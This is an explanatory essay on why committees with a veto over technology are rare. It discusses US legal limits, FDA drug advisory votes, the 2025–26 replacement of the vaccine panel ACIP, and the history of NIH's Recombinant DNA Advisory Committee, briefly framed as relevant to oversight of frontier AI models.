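# Committees with a Veto over Technology: Why They Are Rare and How They Have Fared

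## What a veto over technology is and why most committees only advise

Governments, universities, hospitals and companies often ask outside experts to judge a new technology before anyone uses it. A committee may review a plan to splice genes, the design of a reactor, a trial of a new treatment or a product that handles personal data. Usually the committee gives an opinion and somebody else decides. A few bodies have held a veto, which meant the work could not lawfully go ahead without their approval. The same choice between an advisory committee and one with a veto now arises for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time.

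An advisory committee is a panel whose view the decision-maker may lawfully ignore. A veto body sits outside the project team and can stop anyone from testing or using a technology by refusing, or failing, to approve it. It need not be a committee in the ordinary sense. A public agency with a single head can be a veto body if it is separate from the people who want to proceed.

The weakest power these bodies hold is to advise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, may approve a new drug even after a panel of physicians votes against it. Where approval is binding, work cannot start without it. In the United States, for example, most federally funded or federally regulated research on people needs approval from a committee called an institutional review board (IRB). Approval can also be conditional, as when a nuclear regulator licenses a reactor to run only up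 to a certain power level. Some bodies can also stop something already in use. Data protection authorities, the independent public regulators that enforce privacy law, can order a company to stop processing people's data. Italy's authority gave OpenAI such an order in March 2023, and OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline in the country.

The timing of a veto determines who has to make the case. A developer that needs advance approval must persuade the body before going ahead. A body that can only issue stop orders must notice the problem and build a case while the product is in use and customers come to depend on it.

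### Four questions to ask of any body

A body's title is a poor guide to its strength. Four questions get further:

1. What triggers its review?
2. What is the default rule, that is, what happens if the body does nothing?
3. Who can override it?
4. Who appoints, removes and pays its members?

The law requires some committees to review every case, while others review only the cases an official chooses to bring them. The FDA consulted its outside advisers on 55% of new drug approvals in 2010 and on 6% in 2021, according to *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. That decline did not require abolishing a panel or overruling a vote. The rules that trigger review can also leave gaps. If review depends on federal money, a privately funded laboratory may never face it.

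The default rule determines whether a project waits or proceeds when a body is slow, short of staff or missing half its members. Even an empty board amounts to a ban if projects must wait for its decision, but it is no obstacle if they can proceed without one. If an IRB never gets to a proposal, the study waits. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) works under the opposite rule when it sets the levy that phone companies pay into a subsidy fund. If it doesn't change the figure within 14 days of publishing it, the regulations treat the figure as approved, as the Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025).

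An override is the power of a minister, agency head, court or chief executive to set the body's decision aside. The grounds for using it matter as much as whether it exists. A court that can quash a refusal only for legal error leaves experts far more discretion than a minister who can reverse them over a simple disagreement. An override can also influence decisions without ever being used, since members who expect a reversal may adjust their decisions to avoid one.

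Control over who sits on a committee works in a similar way. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025), the Supreme Court repeated an old observation that officials fear and obey whoever can remove them, who may not be whoever appointed them. Pay has less influence on US federal advisers, many of whom are volunteers. Agencies that do pay a stipend typically pay $200 a day, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. But the host agency usually supplies the staff and the budget, and a panel without staff can examine very little. Appointment, removal and money are also the usual means of capture, in which a body gradually comes to serve those it reviews, or those who appoint it, instead of its stated purpose.

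### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs US federal advisory committees. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), limits them to advisory functions "unless otherwise specifically provided by statute or Presidential directive". The president or a federal officer makes the decision. Before a committee may meet, it must file a charter that describes its duties and, if those duties go beyond advice, names the legal authority for them. A committee therefore gets a veto only if someone with the power to grant one does so in writing, not through habit or an agency head's goodwill.

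The Act also gives officials close control over how the committees work. A committee can meet only when a designated federal officer calls or approves the meeting. The officer may adjourn any meeting in the public interest and, except for presidential committees, must also approve the agenda. Most committees lapse after two years unless the government renews them or a statute sets a different term. When a presidential committee publishes recommendations, the president has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. In return, the Act requires meetings that anyone may attend, detailed minutes, and a membership that balances different points of view.

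Estimates of how many of these committees exist differ. GSA, the General Services Administration, which oversees them, gives a round figure of about 1,000 on a page it updated in April 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted more than 750 across 51 agencies later in 2026. The lower number is probably closer to the truth. GAO, Congress's audit office, found nearly 960 in fiscal 2019, and Bloomberg Law found that the Trump administration ended about 160, or 15% of the total, in the fiscal year to September 2025. If 160 was 15% of the total, roughly 900 remained at that point, before any later closures. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns against the cuts, and it had to calculate its own figure because, it reports, the official database had no figures on terminated committees after 2024.

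None of these tallies separates committees that can decide from committees that can only advise. Congress created more than 580 of the committees that Bloomberg Law counted, so agencies cannot abolish many of them on their own, but a committee created by statute may still have only the power to advise. Counting the charters that name an authority beyond advice would miss most of the bodies of interest, because the Act covers only groups that the government sets up or uses "to obtain advice or recommendations". A body that Congress creates to decide falls outside the Act, and so outside the count. The number of federal bodies with a veto is therefore unknown, but the legal presumption is that a committee only advises unless explicit text gives it more authority.

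### Constitutional limits on handing over the decision

Congress can write an exception into a statute, but two constitutional doctrines, one about private people and one about officials, restrict what the exception may contain.

Lawyers call the restriction on private people the private nondelegation doctrine. The government may not give one group of private citizens the power to govern others, but private experts may make recommendations if a public agency can overrule them. In the leading case, from 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for their whole industry. The Court objected that the producers had interests of their own, often opposed to those of the people they would bind. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject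 or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940. It applied the same reasoning to the phone levy in 2025. A private non-profit company prepares the projections behind the figure, but the FCC appoints the company's board, can revise its numbers and makes the final decision.

Courts have not settled how much control the agency must keep. The test case is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that a 2020 statute allows to propose national rules on doping and track safety, investigate breaches, impose fines and sue. The Federal Trade Commission can reject its rules, but in June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit again found its enforcement power unconstitutional, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026). Other appeals courts have disagreed, according to the Congressional Research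 Service (2026), and Oklahoma and others have asked the Supreme Court to take up the question. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, the government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), describe the corporation as proposing rules and assisting the Commission, which sounds much like the arrangement of 1940. A private safety inspectorate with a statutory power to shut down experiments would face the same challenge, but a company that agreed by contract to let outsiders halt its own project would not, because it would give up only its own freedom of action.

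The limit on officials comes from the Appointments Clause of the Constitution. Anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an "officer". The president must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers without Senate confirmation, but inferior officers must work under the direction of someone the Senate has confirmed.

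*Kennedy v. Braidwood* shows what this means for an expert panel. The US Preventive Services Task Force consists of 16 unpaid volunteers who grade services such as cancer screening. Until 2010 it only advised, and its members were not officers. Then the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover any service with an "A" or "B" grade at no cost to the patient. The members' work had not changed, but their grades now bound other people, and that made the members officers. A business that objected to the coverage rules sued. It argued that the members answered to nobody, because the statute called them "independent", and so needed Senate confirmation.

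The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three, and the panel kept its binding role because the Secretary of Health and Human Services can overrule it. The Court held that the members were inferior officers, since the Secretary can dismiss them at will and can block a grade in the year or more before it takes effect. The majority read "independent" mainly as a protection against undue influence from the members' own universities, hospitals and professional associations.

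If the Secretary does nothing, a Task Force grade becomes binding. In the same department, a vaccine panel's recommendations count for coverage only once the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them. The majority noted in a footnote that the Secretary could put the Task Force under a similar rule by regulation. Officials can also limit the Task Force by keeping it from meeting. It has not met since March 2025, and officials have blocked its meetings four times, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

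A federal panel can make the final decision within the executive branch only if the president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them. Any other panel with binding power needs a Senate-confirmed official above it who can review its decisions. Confirmation no longer brings secure tenure either. In June 2026, as the law firm Sidley explained in *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal by the president.

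Uncertainty about whether a body advises or decides can endanger it, even when it tries to keep to advice. In April 2026 the White House dismissed the entire National Science Board, a group of experts that helps set policy for the National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research. *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the White House cited a 2021 ruling on the Appointments Clause, *United States v. Arthrex*. Congress had dropped Senate confirmation for the board's members in 2011. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, said that the board knew of the ruling and had taken care to call its positions recommendations, not approvals or orders. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, told NPR (2026) that the explanation did not fit the dismissals, because removing the members would not fix a defect in the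 statute.

### Political reasons to keep the decision or give it away

These doctrines bind only the US federal government. European Union law, by contrast, requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence. Yet most expert committees in Europe also only advise, so constitutional law cannot be the whole explanation.

One argument for leaving the decision with the government is that voters will blame it if a reactor fails or a medicine kills, whoever signed the approval, so it should have the power to decide. Chief Justice John Roberts made the constitutional version of this argument in the June 2026 ruling on dismissals, writing that officials must be removable to stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). The argument is weak on the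 president's accountability to the people, because a voter casts one ballot to judge a president on hundreds of matters, and a decision about a laboratory permit is unlikely to sway it.

A more practical complaint is that committees cause delay. Bloomberg Law recalled that White House officials in Donald Trump's first term objected to too many unaccountable committees dragging out regulation. This complaint has more force against a veto, because an advisory committee can hold up a decision only if officials choose to wait for it or a statute obliges them to. The harm from delay is also easier to see than the benefit, since a firm awaiting approval can calculate what each month costs it, but nobody can point to an accident that never happened. The economist Milton Friedman argued the reverse about medicines, saying that the public blames a regulator for approving a bad drug but seldom for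 the patients who died waiting for a good one. Both can be right, and much depends on whether the people who lose from delay know who they are and can organise.

Another reason to let experts only advise is that nobody elected them. They may know better than ministers how likely a harm is, but refusing a technology also means judging how much risk is worth taking for how much benefit. Congress took this view in the findings of the 1972 Act, which reserve decisions to the responsible official. Experts may also have a stake in the field they judge. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, gave conflicts of interest as his reason for dismissing all 17 members of the vaccine panel in June 2025, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. His critics answered that some of the replacements had a record of promoting scepticism about vaccines.

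The best-known argument for giving power away is credible commitment. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government may sincerely promise a policy today and have good reason to abandon it later, and people who foresee this will not believe the promise. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the idea to regulators. A government makes its promise believable by handing the decision to a body it cannot easily overrule, and the standard example is an independent central bank. The Task Force was a weak commitment by that test. The Affordable Care Act declared its members free from political pressure "to the extent practicable", but a politician could still dismiss them and block their grades.

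Another reason for a veto is public trust. People may accept a risky technology more readily if someone with nothing to gain from it could have blocked it and chose not to. But the evidence from recent US disputes only supports openness and broad participation, which an advisory committee can also provide. Phil Duffy, a physicist who worked in the Biden White House, told Nature, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that the government's national climate assessments had "a lot more credibility" than a 2025 report by five researchers whom the energy secretary had picked and who met in private. The assessments went through several rounds of public comment and expert review.

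Delegation also shifts blame. Morris Fiorina argued in 1982 that legislators may delegate to pass responsibility for unpopular costs to an agency, and Christopher Hood described many such manoeuvres in *The Blame Game* (2011). A minister who must either deny a treatment to desperate patients or permit something that half the country finds abhorrent has an obvious reason to hand the decision to a board. But a minister can often avoid blame without giving up any power, by citing a friendly advisory committee when it agrees and ignoring it when it does not. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at the National Institutes of Health, said of the remade US health panels that officials were using them to certify policies they already wanted. The desire to avoid blame should therefore produce many advisory committees and few vetoes, except where the public distrusts the official so much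 that citing a committee's advice would convince nobody.

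## Drug and vaccine committees: how far advice goes without a veto

The FDA itself has a veto, but the outside experts who advise it can only recommend. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, is also advisory in name, but Congress has attached consequences to its votes in two health laws, so a vote can decide who pays for a vaccine. Both agencies answer to the same health secretary.

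### How a drug committee meets and votes

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the agency appoints members for terms of up to four years, usually after a public call for nominations, and the commissioner or the health secretary can remove them. The two committees that review opioids each have 11 core voting members, including a consumer representative, and the agency can add temporary members who know a meeting's subject. Staff check every member's financial interests before each meeting. These checks led to 15 recusals across 17 meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025.

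The agency also decides whether to hold a meeting. It mostly refers new kinds of medicine and hard cases, and it must give written reasons when it approves a new drug without a referral, as Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* notes. At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present the evidence, the members question them, and outsiders can usually comment. The members then vote on questions the FDA has written. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), the usual question is whether to approve the drug or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. But the question can be narrower. In July 2026 the agency asked a panel whether the results of a melanoma trial could be evaluated and were clinically meaningful, and the panel voted yes by 10 to 3, according to Carey's *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*.

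The FDA has complained of a "persistent misconception" that the votes bind it, according to McCaughan, in *US FDA Wants Advice About Advisory Committees*.

### How often the agency follows a vote

The misconception is understandable, because the FDA usually does what its committees recommend. For *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) collected the minutes of 409 meetings that 18 human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. They took the majority vote as the recommendation and used the agency's announcements, drug labels and approval database to trace what it did next. The FDA acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that they could compare with an outcome.

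Votes on whether to approve a new drug made up most of the sample. For these, the result depends on when one counts:

| Vote on a new drug | FDA had followed it after one year | FDA had followed it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| No | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because the researchers left out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced. After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its advisers on 22 drugs and more lenient on 8. By November 2022, it was stricter on 5 and more lenient on 20. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote.

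Many of the late approvals probably rested on new evidence, so the agency was not always overruling its experts. But the FDA seldom asked the experts to review that evidence, and held a second vote on only eight drugs. Six of them had lost the first vote and won the second, and the FDA approved all eight. A no vote therefore works more like a demand for better data than a prohibition, and the agency usually judges for itself whether the company's new data are good enough.

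High agreement between the committees and the FDA does not prove that the committees influence it. They may persuade the agency, or they may predict what it was going to do anyway. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA may organise meetings to favour the answer it wants. Their data cannot separate these explanations, and the agency chose which drugs to refer. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, infers that the FDA uses committees for legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. That may be so, but agreement rates alone are weak evidence of motive. An earlier analysis of votes from 2008 to 2015 found that the FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time and, when it did, was more often stricter than they were than more lenient.

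### Aducanumab, 2020 to 2024

The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials after an interim analysis predicted failure. Fuller data then suggested that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit.

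In November 2020 the FDA asked its neurology committee whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 members said no, and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three members resigned. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Kesselheim also wrote the study of 409 meetings with three others, so it is partly the work of a participant in the dispute.

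The FDA had changed the grounds for approval. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease to reach patients if it improves a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For this drug, the measure was the removal of amyloid. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. The committee had not voted on whether amyloid removal justified approval, and officials had told its members that they were not relying on that argument, so the agency could disregard the vote without answering it directly.

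Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, did more than the committee to stop the drug. In 2022 it restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and sales stayed tiny. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would abandon the drug, saying it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The committee's public objection did not by itself keep the drug off the market, but it may have made Medicare's restriction easier to defend.

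### Fewer meetings in 2025 and a partial return in 2026

The FDA has also convened its drug advisory committees less often. Daval and colleagues found that the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop convening experts to vote on individual drugs.

According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, Tidmarsh thought the meetings took a great deal of work and were redundant now that the FDA had begun publishing the letters in which it explains rejections. He thought experts could spend their time better on general questions, such as how to measure benefit in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, replied that the letters explain decisions already made, while meetings let people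 comment before the agency decides. Lurie's argument is stronger. Publishing rejection letters also gives the public no information about drugs the agency approves, such as aducanumab.

No committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA went against three of seven committee votes in 2025, compared with a disagreement rate of 16% from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* lists the three disagreements as two approvals after negative votes and one rejection after a positive vote.

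Meanwhile the commissioner, Marty Makary, held panels of handpicked scientists on subjects such as hormone replacement therapy. FDA officials told GAO that these panels fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act and its rules on balance and openness. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research charity, complained that the public had no chance to review the hormone panel's materials or comment on them.

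The committees became busier in the summer of 2026, and one case suggests that a meeting can confirm what the agency already thinks. In 2025 an FDA official cancelled a meeting on a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the agency then rejected the treatment. A committee considered it in July 2026 and decided that the company had not proved a benefit (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA rejected it again in November, this time accusing the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

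Another committee, by contrast, narrowly backed letting specialist pharmacies make four peptides (small protein fragments popular with wellness influencers) that the FDA had restricted three years earlier over safety concerns. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called the result a victory for the agenda of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

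In September 2026 the FDA (2026) called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for members. Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that by 1 December another acting commissioner had replaced the one who announced the search. Because the agency has so much discretion over the committees, a change of leadership can revive them or leave them idle again.

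### How vaccine votes acquired legal force

ACIP dates from 1964. Working groups review the evidence on a vaccine, the full committee votes in public, and the director of the CDC decides whether to adopt the recommendation. Two statutes later gave these recommendations more force.

In 1993 Congress created Vaccines for Children, a programme that buys vaccines for children who lack insurance, have Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or qualify in other ways. It serves about half of all American children. The statute requires the health secretary to use the list of vaccines that ACIP establishes and revises, and ACIP's members vote on that list separately from their medical recommendations. The Affordable Care Act made ACIP's recommendations binding on most health insurers once the CDC director adopts them, as it did with the Preventive Services Task Force's grades.

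Neither law lets ACIP keep a vaccine off the market. The FDA licenses vaccines, and doctors can give a licensed vaccine that the committee has never endorsed. ACIP's veto is over public money, because a new vaccine cannot join the free programme until the committee's members vote for it. For a family that cannot pay for the vaccine, this may be little different from keeping it off the market. If the committee does nothing, the programme keeps the vaccines already on its list but adds no new ones.

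### The secretary replaces the panel

Kennedy's case for dismissing all 17 members in June 2025 went beyond conflicts of interest. In the *Wall Street Journal*, he argued that the committee had become a rubber stamp for vaccines and that only a clean sweep would restore public confidence. The health department added that the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028 if the members had served out their terms. That last reason is unrelated to conflicts and implies that an elected government should not have to wait to control the panel.

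Critics answered that members already had to declare their interests and abstain from votes that affected them. The health economist Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy's charge therefore fits the committee of 2000 much better than the one he dismissed, although the figures cover only declared conflicts and his complaint was partly about a wider closeness to the industry.

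The new members voted in June 2025 against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September they stopped broadly recommending COVID-19 vaccines and left the decision to individual patients and their clinicians. In December they stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative. Supporters noted that several other rich countries do not vaccinate all newborns against hepatitis B. Opponents replied that testing misses some infected mothers and that the panel had seen no new evidence of harm.

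The CDC director could have refused to adopt these votes. But the White House had dismissed the director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025, less than a month after she took office. Monarez told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she promise in advance to approve the panel's recommendations. Kennedy denied this. His deputy became acting director and adopted the September and December votes.

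In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. Techdirt, a site openly hostile to Kennedy, reported no sign that the new panel had asked for the change. If so, the department bypassed even members Kennedy had chosen.

### What courts, medical societies and states did

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. He blocked 13 appointees, set aside the new panel's votes and blocked the January cuts (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The government appealed only the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said that Murphy had not explained in his order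 what legal authority allowed it.

ACIP had not met between the March ruling and that hearing. The government blamed the order, arguing that a court might block any new appointee too. The medical groups had said in June that the government was at fault because the department had stalled its own appeal for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. That same month, the department issued a new charter that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. It is taking nominations for new members until 31 December 2026.

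Medical societies have published their own recommendations. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called them "a Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace a working committee. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said that no vaccine policy was moving forward, including decisions about the free vaccine programme. Both spoke at a conference covered in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes IDSA Reporter, was among the plaintiffs.

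Some states acted earlier. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine guidance, and Massachusetts told insurers to cover the vaccines its health department recommended. The main insurers' association promised that its members would keep covering every vaccine that was recommended on 1 September 2025 until the end of 2026. These measures protect many patients, but states cannot regulate the health plans that large employers fund themselves, and they cannot add vaccines to the federal list.

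### Binding votes without secure members

Congress gave ACIP's votes legal force but left its members as easy to dismiss as any other advisers. This gave health secretaries a reason to take over the committee, because they need its votes to change what the free vaccine programme buys. When a secretary dislikes a drug committee's view, the FDA can ignore it. For six decades no secretary had dismissed the whole vaccine panel, but only custom had prevented it.

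If nobody could remove its members, a committee that really was captured could direct public spending for years, and voters would have no remedy. That risk better justifies removing members for misconduct, or replacing them gradually, than dismissing 17 people at once. But US constitutional law makes even modest protection difficult, since the Task Force kept its binding role partly because the secretary could dismiss its members at will.

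The legal tie made the takeover slower and more visible. The new members had to vote in public, and the plaintiffs could challenge both the votes and the appointments under a statute. The court could unseat the replacements and restore the old recommendations, but it left ACIP without a quorum, and the free programme still cannot add a vaccine until the committee votes.

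## The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, 1974 to 2019

Unlike ACIP, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee acquired something close to a veto without a statute. It advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, on experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. For about twenty years, institutions that took NIH money for this work could not run the most sensitive experiments until the committee had voted and the NIH director had approved them. NIH gave up this power of approval in 1997, and in 2019 it stopped convening the committee to review individual experiments.

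### From a voluntary pause to a federal committee

At a summer course in 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biologist Paul Berg, described a plan to splice a monkey virus to a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. Others on the course worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. One of them, Robert Pollack, called Berg to talk him out of the experiment, and Berg dropped it, as Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a federal bioethics commission.

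By 1973 other researchers were splicing genes in bacteria. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new abilities to resist antibiotics or make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The panel also asked NIH to set up a committee to write safety rules, and NIH did so that October, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014).

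About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They concluded that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment, but that some experiments should wait. The new committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. Cook-Deegan knew of no violation of the voluntary pause.

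### How advice became a veto

The committee drafted full guidelines, the public commented on them, and Donald Fredrickson, by then the NIH director, issued them in June 1976 (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Some officials wanted to turn them into formal regulations, but the government never did. Over a few years, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and none became law.

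NIH relied on its grants instead. An institution that accepted NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines, and from 1978 this covered all its recombinant DNA experiments, including those funded by others. Local biosafety committees checked the precautions in each laboratory. Proposals in the most sensitive categories went to the national committee, which discussed them in public and voted. The director then decided whether to approve them. If the committee or the director did nothing, the experiment could not go ahead, and a scientist who started it anyway put future funding at risk.

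The director therefore always held the formal power, but appointed no rival panel and usually acted on the committee's decision. The committee's approval alone was not enough, as a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, discovered in early 1977. Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned, in a carrier molecule that the committee had provisionally approved but the director had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically inferior and proved less safe. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action, although a federal judge in a later patent case doubted that they had found all the facts.

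An investigation could interrupt a scientist's funding even if he had broken no rules. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who had helped write the guidelines and thought the dangers were imaginary, went without his recombinant DNA grants for five months while officials looked into missing paperwork. They concluded that his laboratory had complied throughout.

NIH could not compel a company that took none of its money to follow the guidelines. Firms could submit experiments voluntarily, and many followed the guidelines anyway. Some states and cities required compliance, and a court might judge a firm against the guidelines if its experiment harmed somebody. In June 1985 a federal judge ruled that NIH could review industry proposals but did not have to, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. When the company Advanced Genetic Sciences wanted to conduct an outdoor experiment, the Environmental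 Protection Agency issued the permit and was sued in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

### Martin Cline's experiment abroad

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. He treated one in Israel and the other in Italy. The experiment failed. The Institute of Medicine concluded that he had gone abroad to avoid the committee's oversight.

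The rules still applied to Cline when he went abroad. The guidelines covered molecules made with federal research money, and separate rules on human subjects covered researchers at his university wherever they worked. Cook-Deegan considered the breach of the human subjects rules much more serious than the breach of the guidelines.

Accounts of the penalty differ. The Institute of Medicine wrote that Cline was barred from NIH funding. Cook-Deegan reported that he resigned as chair of his department, lost several grants early and, for three years, had to include the investigation's findings with any request for NIH money. Cook-Deegan's version is more likely to be right, since that requirement would have served no purpose if Cline had been barred from funding. The Los Angeles Times' *More Labs Than Patients* reported in 1987 that NIH had terminated two grants, and that researchers racing to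 attempt gene therapy still feared ending up like him. The committee could not prevent the experiment, but Cline's loss of grants and position evidently worried others who might have tried the same thing.

### The 1984 order against a field trial

The 1976 guidelines banned the release of modified organisms into the environment. Two years later NIH allowed its director to waive the ban case by case. In September 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, asked to spray crops with bacteria altered so that they no longer triggered frost.

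The committee backed the plan by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. The director thought the margin too narrow and postponed approval. The scientists then cut the number of test sites from six to one, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour, and the director approved the trial in June 1983.

Three environmental groups and two individuals, including the activist Jeremy Rifkin, then sued under a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In May 1984, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, Judge John Sirica blocked the Berkeley trial and any further NIH approvals of outdoor releases. The appeals court upheld the order against the trial in 1985 but lifted the one against further approvals.

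In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit harshly criticized the review. The judges found that the record dealt with the spread of the bacteria in a single sentence, copied almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal. That sentence said that wind or insects might carry some bacteria away but that few would survive. Nobody had examined what the survivors might do. The Berkeley case suggests that experts can vote unanimously after very little inquiry. A congressional subcommittee had already warned that the advisory committee lacked the expertise to judge environmental hazards.

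One of the three judges, George MacKinnon, agreed with the result but defended the scientists. He wrote that the altered bacteria closely resembled natural ones, so the members had good reason to see no risk. He also blamed the plaintiffs for delay because they had sent no comments when NIH invited them to.

The ruling also strengthened the approval requirement. The university argued that a court could not stop it, partly because it needed NIH's approval only as a condition of federal funding. The judges replied that the university had accepted that condition and could not lawfully proceed without a valid approval. The court thus held a grant recipient to the guidelines even though they were not regulations. But the ruling also made the committee's approvals easier to attack, because opponents who lost the vote could now challenge the quality of the review.

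### The first gene transfers into patients

*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that the committee's original work was winding down by 1982 because laboratory research had proved generally safe. That year a presidential commission on medical ethics suggested that the committee take on experiments that put genes into people. The commission's report was partly a response to a letter from Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders, who complained that no agency adequately controlled genetic engineering. Cline's experiment had added to the pressure for oversight.

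A new working group wrote more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer. NIH published them in 1985, three years before the committee approved its first written plan for a human trial. Applicants therefore knew what the committee would ask before they had patients waiting, which is rare for a new technology.

The first applicants included Steven Rosenberg, a cancer surgeon whose team wanted to insert a marker gene into patients to gather information rather than to cure them. The committee split over the plan in 1988. In *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, Rosenberg recalls that the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, refused to act without a unanimous vote. Rosenberg found this strange because even his own group seldom agreed unanimously on contentious questions. His team supplied more data, and in December the committee approved the protocol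 by 13 votes to none, with one abstention.

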